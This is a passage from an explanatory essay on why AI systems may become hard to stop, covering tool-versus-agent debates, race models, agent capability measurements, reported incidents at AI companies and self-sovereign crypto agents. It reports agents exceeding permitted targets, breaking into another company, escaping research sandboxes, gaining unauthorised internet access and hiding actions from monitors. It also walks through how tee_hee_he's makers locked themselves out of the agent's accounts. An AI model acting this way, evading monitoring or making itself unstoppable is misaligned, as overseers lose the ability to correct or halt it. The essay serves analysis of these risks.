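Branwen cites high-frequency trading as a case where this has already happened, since no profitable firm in that business can put many people between its program and the market. When Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned in 2012, losses mounted before anyone could find the problem and intervene. He also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A person who only approves a machine's suggestions also loses the skill to judge them, much as a driver who always follows directions forgets the roads. Nobody then knows when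 to use the off switch, even though it still works.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the answer to some question changes from no to yes, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs about a thousand examples if they come from random points, but only ten if it can choose the points, because it can ask about the middle, discard half the line and repeat. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games, and became superhuman only when it played against itself and could explore positions that people never reached. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough data and training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

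This argument is less relevant to stopping machines than it seems, because Branwen counts almost any choice a system makes as an action, including which part of a picture to examine and how long to keep computing. A program that picks its own training examples is an agent in his sense, but it has no reason to resist being switched off unless it also pursues some result in the world and knows that people might interrupt it. His economic argument is more troubling, since the customers he describes want results in the world.

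The essay *Tools want to become agents* gives another reason the boundary may be unstable. If a person asks a tool for the best plan for reaching a goal, the plan should use the person's resources well, and the most powerful of these may be the tool itself. Its best advice may therefore be to let it do the work. The person can refuse, but someone who has come to trust the advice and is short of time may well agree.

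Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed case on the other side. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers could provide every capability people want from a general agent as a collection of services. One system would translate, another would design molecules, and others would write software or build new services. Together they would be as general as any single agent, but none would need a broad goal of its own, and even a very good translation system would not need a plan to stay switched on.

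Drexler used medical research as one of his case studies. The work is already divided among people with many different jobs, including running experiments, allocating money, reviewing proposals and treating patients. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one generic system to learn. If separate systems do the jobs, developers can test each one alone, limit what it knows and use other systems to check it for mistakes. He saw no technical advantage in handing the whole field to a single agent. If safety doesn't have to slow development much, he wrote, then "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk".

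Drexler also answered the argument from speed. A machine may have to respond to an attack or a price change within milliseconds, but people can still take their time deciding what it should try to achieve, with very good advice from other machines. He therefore thought that competition gave surprisingly little reason to hand over strategic decisions. This is a good reply to much of what Branwen says. It works less well for stopping a machine, because that decision sometimes can't wait. Knight Capital's managers never gave up control of their strategy, but they needed to halt a program within minutes and couldn't.

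Drexler thought it likely that somebody would build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. He admitted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people might build agents to pursue open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible.

Branwen's forecast about the market has held up best of these. Companies now sell agents that carry out long pieces of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Branwen, that users want agents and they make business sense. The book's supporters want AI development to stop, but this description of the industry is hardly controversial. Karnofsky's picture was accurate for about a decade, while the most widely used AI systems answered questions and left the acting to people. He was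 also right that working out what to do can be separated from doing it, but this has helped the builders of agents, because once a model can work out what to do, a programmer can connect it to a computer and let it act.

The record on intelligence is more mixed. Language models got much of their broad ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is closer to how Karnofsky's tools would learn than to how Branwen's self-directed explorers would. But Branwen notes that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents well even though it had only learned to predict text. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide general ability collectively, but single general models now translate, write software and answer medical questions. He was more accurate in expecting developers to adapt AI to particular jobs, and to use it to speed up AI research without any one program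 rewriting itself. He also claimed in a section title that general agents would offer "no compelling value", but buyers have so far disagreed.

### Releasing a system that might not stop

None of this explains why a developer would release a system without being sure it could be stopped. When engineers can't make a plane safe, people usually don't fly in it. Carlsmith expects the same of AI when the danger is obvious. If cleaning robots keep killing people's cats, for example, manufacturers will have trouble selling them. Even a reckless company tests its products, and it will not knowingly ship one that ignores instructions during testing.

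The systems to worry about are the ones that pass their tests. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan military campaigns and win elections for whoever consults them. They work well as long as the rewards are right, but they don't care about people, and some would seize power if it got them more food. During a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to use them. A political candidate who refused on principle to consult them would lose to one who did. As more people relied on them for more things, the chimpanzees would sooner or later come across an opportunity to seize power that nobody had tested them on.

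A developer deciding whether to build such a system has to weigh the chance that it will misbehave against what the developer stands to gain or lose. Carlsmith lists profit, power, prestige, the chance to cure diseases and the excitement of discovery among the attractions. Even a system that later misbehaves can provide some of these, since it can earn money in the meantime. The developer may also expect to contain any trouble.

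The developer also does not bear most of the cost if things go badly. As an invented example, suppose a release that goes well earns a company $10 billion and benefits everyone else by $20 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the company loses control of the system, in which case it would lose everything it owns, worth $100 billion, and everyone else would lose $5 trillion.

- For the company, the release is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.
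- For everyone together, including the company, it is worth 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 5,100 = −21.3.

It is in the company's interest to release the system at any risk below about 9%, but the release is worthwhile for everyone together only if the risk is below about 0.6%. Between these figures, a careful and well-informed company would release a system that the rest of the world should not want. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where the people who burn fuel suffer little of the damage. But he notes that an AI disaster could quickly kill the people who caused it, which gives them a personal reason to be careful that someone burning coal lacks. How much this restrains them depends on the odds. People have knowingly risked their lives for glory, money, their country and scientific discovery, especially when they thought the risk was small.

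Developers may also underestimate the risk. Their estimates depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how closely their tests resemble the real world, and whether the system behaves better when it recognises a test. A system with long-term goals would have reason to do this until its release.

Overconfidence becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. Suppose a certain kind of system is unsafe, and each developer that builds one has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance of a release is 10% with one developer, but rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten who judge independently. Whichever developer makes the mistake releases the system, even if most of the others judge correctly. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In practice, developers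 hire from the same pool and use similar tests, so their errors would overlap. This would make the chance of a release lower than 65%, but it would also make developers more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Fear of a rival can also push developers toward such systems, because making a system easy to stop takes time that could go into making it more capable. A developer that would have spent another six months on this work may skip it if a competitor will use those months to get ahead. The competitor may then cut its own testing for the same reason. Carlsmith adds that if careful developers refuse to cut this work, the least careful developers may end up with the most capable systems.

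### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had already modeled this fear mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

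Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, and how much that matters depends on the maximum capability *μ*. The extra point is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.1 and nearly irrelevant if they range from 0 to 10. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

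In one example, two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 for Team A and 0.5 for Team B. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Team B gets nothing whether A succeeds or causes a disaster, so it will accept almost any risk to win. It can raise its score to 0.5 by dropping its precautions. To stay ahead, A can have a safety level of at most 0.2, so it wins the race with an 80% chance of disaster. A would like to be more careful, but B would then overtake it with no precautions at all.

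If the enmity is now 0.5, B gets half the value of its own success when A succeeds. When A chooses a safety level *s*, B can expect 0.5 × *s* from letting A win. To overtake A, B would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, so winning would be worth about *s* − 0.2 to it. Overtaking is better for B only if *s* − 0.2 is greater than 0.5 × *s*, which happens when *s* is above 0.4. Team A can therefore choose a safety level as high as 0.4 without giving B a reason to overtake it. In general, this limit is the leader's lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.2, the same lead would allow complete safety.

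Armstrong and colleagues also derive the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do so for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their equations give these values:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
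|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes each of these cases worse. Less enmity between the teams helps, and so does a technology that depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then sees its chance of winning as equal to any other's, whatever its real strength. Trimming its precautions slightly makes it a little more likely to win, but also increases the risk in every case where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. A team has more reason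 to cut precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

Some of these results reverse under other conditions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is lower when the teams know everything about each other than when each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

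In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI researchers had almost no idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That is less true now that developers publish test scores and can try out each other's products. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups could reduce the danger by merging, building trust, sharing discoveries or choosing lines of research where recklessness gains little. Some remedies conflict. For example, secrecy about capabilities can make a race safer in their model, but it also makes trust harder to build.

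The model's alarming risk estimates depend heavily on enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. Few executives would say that of a competitor, though a government might come closer to that view of a hostile state. If two teams know each other's capabilities and the maximum capability is 1, cutting the enmity from 1 to 0.2 reduces the average risk from 67% to 19%. A 19% risk is still terrible, but the drop suggests that the model applies better to bitter rivals than to ordinary firms.

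The model also has a single prize, a single chance to win it and no government. Each team knows exactly how dangerous its own project is, and customers don't care about the danger. Carlsmith says of such models in general that "the concrete mess of social and political reality" is another matter. The 67% figure is therefore not a forecast, but the model does show that a team can prefer complete safety, know precisely how much danger it is creating and still choose to create it.

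### Customers, courts and reputation

Carlsmith points out that competition need not ruin safety. Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't generally sell untested drugs, an example for which he cites a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Customers, regulators and the threat of lawsuits can make it unprofitable for any firm to let safety fall below a certain level. AI developers face some of the same pressures, which work against the incentives in the race model.

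Customers give developers the most immediate reason to make a model reasonably obedient, since one that misunderstands requests or ignores corrections is a bad product. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, which contained a good deal of medical knowledge that users struggled to extract because it had learned to continue text, not to help anyone. Making such a model do what its users want also makes it worth more. Up to this point, the safety tax is negative and LeCun's comparison with car brakes is fair.

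Customers can only reward what they notice. A buyer will see within a week whether an agent follows instructions, but she is unlikely to find out whether it would accept being switched off halfway through its most valuable task, because she will probably never try. A developer that spends a year and a lot of money making sure of this has little evidence of the benefit to show her. She may even prefer a product that is slightly worse in this respect, since an agent that asks permission at every step is tiresome. The market therefore supplies plenty of everyday obedience but much less of the obedience that matters only in rare situations.

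Reputation and the law can punish failures that customers didn't foresee. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 led to direct costs of about $20 billion, by the estimate Carlsmith gives, and to tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Boeing knew before the crashes that an unsafe plane would be ruinous, but it sold the plane anyway. A penalty deters a company only if the company believes it could fail in that way, so penalties do little to deter overconfident companies.

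Lawsuits also deter a company less when the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. In the invented example above, if a court could make the company pay for all the harm, its expected gain of 8.9 would become a loss of about 41, and it would not release the system. But the company owns only 100 and already loses all of that if things go wrong, so being liable for another 5,000 does not affect its decision. Liability works well for an agent that empties one customer's bank account, because the victim can prove what happened and the company can pay. As the possible disaster gets larger, the share of the harm that any company could pay for gets smaller.

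## What AI companies have built, sold and held back

If Branwen and Carlsmith are right, companies should by now be building agents that do long tasks with little supervision. They should also spend money on control when they would lose customers or damage their reputation without it, and spend much less otherwise. The record up to December 2026 allows a rough check on both predictions. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which want to look capable to investors and careful to everyone else.

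### How much an agent can do alone

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

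METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In the curve's simplest form, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* has a 1/(1 + *t*/*h*) chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. If *h* is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. METR also fits how steeply the curve falls, so the exact percentages vary between models.

Horizons have grown quickly. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12. (Anthropic and OpenAI are both frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time.)

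The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." In May 2026, when METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that all values above 16 hours were unreliable.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR finds that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, which makes supervision harder. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a supervisor who looks in once an hour has to check work that would have taken a person four hours.

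METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. The human times come from people new to the project, like freelancers, so someone who already knew the project would be faster.

The time horizon also has a statistical problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier than tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this reading, part of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, and the later growth is better evidence of progress.

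METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker where the work required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

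*How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and that developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping those scores rising.

### Agents at work inside the companies

In its November report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models.

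A 46% success rate is too low for someone who needs to rely on the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to account for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give agents. Forecasters' estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

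This is somewhat reassuring, since someone who can rely on an agent for only 15 minutes has to keep checking on it, and can stop it when she does. But OpenAI's researchers already hand work to agents that aren't reliable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In separate questions, OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. An agent that fails half the time is evidently still worth using if trying again is easy and the failures are easy to spot.

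OpenAI wants agents to take over more of this work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), it aims to have an AI system by March 2028 that can do research to advance both AI and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Yet in its November report, OpenAI denied that its measurements mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people.

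These positions are compatible, because an AI system that does research could work under human direction. But a company with such a system would have to keep deciding how much direction to give it, and Branwen's calculation about the slow human check would apply each time. If the company cut the check to save time, the AI system would make many of the decisions about how to build the next one.

### Agents on the market

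The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Ozisik, Casper, Kolt and colleagues) surveys 30 leading AI agents, using public information and emails with developers. It grades their autonomy from Level 1 to Level 5, with higher levels leaving less for people to do.

Chat agents were at Levels 1 to 3, because they stop and wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which click through websites on someone's behalf, were at Levels 4 and 5 and left users few chances to intervene once a task had started. Business agents were at Level 1 or 2 while an employee configured them, but once deployed they often ran at Levels 3 to 5, starting work when triggered by an event, with nobody involved. This is close to what Branwen predicted, although the chat agents show that there is still a market for something like Karnofsky's tools.

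The developers disclosed little about safety. According to the AI Agent Index, they published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no third-party testing. Only four had their own system card, a document describing a system's tests and risks. Developers published capability scores for nine agents, but often without matching safety results. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the same imbalance.

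Many of the systems also had no documented way to shut down a rogue agent, according to a ZDNET article that the research blog beSpacific excerpts in *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*. ZDNET added that it was unclear from public information whether anyone could monitor the individual steps of many business agents.

Developers may have built ways to stop their agents without documenting them. Many of these products run on servers that somebody controls and can presumably shut off. The survey also describes 2025, and developers may have published more since. But a customer who has never read how to stop an agent will probably be slow to do it when something goes wrong. The imbalance also fits a market in which customers reward only what they notice.

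Companies can sell control more easily after a public failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it called Astra "our most aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI supported this with a new test based on the July incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time.

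OpenAI designed this test itself and chose to publish the result. A test built around a known failure also reveals little about the next failure. The result is still evidence for LeCun's side of the argument, because customers want a model that stays within its limits, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to supply one.

### Two pauses

The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to stop some of its work. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when the things it tries succeed. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also stopped using its frontier models for research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each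 type of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also had reason to be careful because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical", its safety rules' threshold for dangerous hacking ability. In the August announcement, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures for either.

OpenAI has given a figure for one part of the safety tax. It now runs automated monitors over its most capable models when they use tools in training and testing, and the monitors need computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. On a fixed budget, about 83 of every 100 units of computing power run the models and 17 run the monitors. That overhead is substantial but bearable. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents, so they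 apparently value the agents more than the computing power this kind of monitoring uses. The comparison is loose, since the percentages refer to different pools of computing power and the 30% is an answer to a hypothetical question.

In a September post, OpenAI presented the August pause as proof that it would slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. It also acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

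Another pause followed within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company resumed training after 11 days, on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the 11-day pause in its frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments it uses for research. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and had found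 no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

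LeCun could fairly count these pauses as evidence for his view. A company saw that its system was unsafe, stopped, looked for the causes and made repairs. This is roughly how aviation became safe. OpenAI also reported in November that the number of workweeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the growth sped up after the July incident.

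But OpenAI paused only after the failures. It admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It could have paid for wider monitoring before July, but did so only after its agents had broken into another company. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop for a couple of weeks when its own agents have caused public trouble, but much weaker evidence that it would stop over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, or stay stopped for a year while a rival carried on.

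### Asking everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, supported the call, according to The Indian Express. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Huang's business depends on AI companies buying more chips, so he had an obvious interest in the outcome.

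From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one.

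METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered this number very uncertain. The researchers mostly used AI as an assistant rather than handing it whole projects. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

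Others doubt that AI explains so much of the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out other kinds of spending. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

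Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The Indian Express reports that the company had completed training runs for three unreleased models since July, the last in September or October. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which Scripps News expected might be the largest such sale ever, and it had sold them by 20 November.

A company in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled would also behave this way, though critics could call it hypocrisy. If Amodei fears losing the lead to a less careful rival, he can ask for a joint slowdown while speeding up without contradicting himself. But then his concern will not slow Anthropic unless its rivals slow down too.

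The rivals' support committed none of them to a particular speed, and OpenAI restarted training less than three weeks after Amodei's call. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Pauses that short would hardly offset an acceleration like Anthropic's. A developer improving at 1.9 times its old pace could stop all progress for 25 days and still average about 1.8 times its old pace over the year.

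Anthropic also had the right to redact confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Naam called the redactions irresponsible. This is the conflict between secrecy and trust that Armstrong and colleagues noticed in their model. McCandlish pointed to Anthropic's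 commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help with trust if the evaluators are allowed to report what they find.

Companies also set their own safety thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises precautions as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. He may have good reasons to disagree with Cotra, but because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic makes the final judgment itself.

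A government could change these incentives by holding every company to the same rule, so that none would lose its lead by being careful. The Trump administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves. That may change, because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties have started an AI safety caucus in the House, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to make companies disclose how much they use AI to build new AI and have that use audited. OpenAI has also called for mandatory public reporting of this kind. Such reports would show voters and rivals how fast each company was advancing, though a company could comply without slowing down.

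## Who else might build one, on purpose or through carelessness

Frontier developers lose customers if nobody can stop their agents, but a small group of builders, mostly from the cryptocurrency world, values agents because they are hard to stop. They build self-sovereign agents, which hold their own funds and credentials and keep themselves running without a human operator.

### A chatbot with its own passwords

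An early example was tee_hee_he, a chatbot on X, formerly Twitter. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates its launch to 29 October 2024. Nous Research, an AI company, built it with people from the blockchain groups Teleport and Flashbots, and their aim was to prove that no human was writing its posts. Truth Terminal, a popular bot of the time, had a human operator who could have posted anything in its name. He could promise not to, but nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password. The makers of tee_hee_he arranged never to know it:

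1. They ran the agent's program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change.
2. They gave the program the passwords to an email account and an X account.
3. The program replaced both passwords with new ones that it generated inside the seal, and closed the other ways for a person to get back in.
4. The processor issued a signed certificate that named the account and identified the code, so outsiders could check the claim against the published program.
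5. The agent then posted every 30 minutes. It also had a cryptocurrency wallet whose key never left the seal.

The makers of tee_hee_he kept two safeguards. The program would release the passwords to its administrator after seven days, and it ran on a single machine that they could unplug. The language model that wrote its posts ran elsewhere, through a commercial service called OpenRouter. For that week, the makers could not correct tee_hee_he or post in its name, but they could shut it down within seconds.

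The seal is not perfect either. AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that researchers with physical access to a server had broken the secrecy of its sealed memory. AMD plans no fix because it never promised protection against physical attacks. The attack requires physical access, so it helps only someone who can find the machine.

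### Agents that breed

Spore.fun took people further out of the process. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of it. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends almost entirely on attention, advertises it on X, and pays for its own computing with the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

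There were two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Trading bots had bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to write defences for the agents, which were meant to survive without help. Pranksters found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would store it in memory and repeat it. X could suspend any of the agents' accounts, and the developers had kept a kill switch.

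Hu and Rong later wrote in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that even the people who deploy such agents cannot terminate them on their own, which contradicts their own case study. They are more convincing when they argue in the same paper that resistance to being overridden is a matter of degree and depends on what the agent runs on. An agent is especially hard to override if it runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) gives the example of The DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that went wrong in 2016. Halting it took a disputed change to the whole network.

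### Why anyone would want this

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents, including developers, founders and researchers, for *Trustless Autonomy*. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, with speakers such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

The main motive was trust, because people who put money into a crypto project worry that its founders will sell their holdings and disappear. One developer said this can't happen if the agent holds the keys. Others distrusted any company with the power to change the rules, or liked the idea of an agent that would carry out a group's policy even when nobody was awake to approve it.

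Some customers want a machine that the seller can't switch off. A kill switch would put the seller back in charge, and the easiest way to prevent that is to lock everybody out, including the customer. This partly answers the objection that nobody would buy a machine they can't switch off.

The same people worried about what they were making. Language models produce false information, and a sealed agent keeps acting on its mistakes. One developer said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. Another said his team remained legally responsible for whatever an agent did because they kept it running, even though they had not launched its token. Several added that most current agents would stop working if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to a model. Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully foreseen many of these problems before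 deployment.

The interviewees were few, and most came through personal referrals, so the study explains why some builders do this but not how many there are. It does show that a builder can want an agent to be free of human control without wanting it to do harm.

People could also build an unstoppable system through carelessness. Most owners put agents on this kind of infrastructure to earn money, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which considers what happens to the agents when their owners die. If an owner leaves no instructions, the program may go on paying its own bills, with nobody who knows it exists or can stop it.

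### What full independence would take

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, list four properties that such an agent needs:

- **Operational independence:** it works without anyone overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it earns and spends enough to keep going without a sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so no single party can easily shut it down.
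- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods and tools when conditions change.

Resource autonomy requires an agent's expected income to cover its total running costs, including computing, fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. At those rates, an agent would have about $32 a week left for other costs. The figures come from different systems and from people with something to promote, but they suggest that breaking even is no longer absurd.

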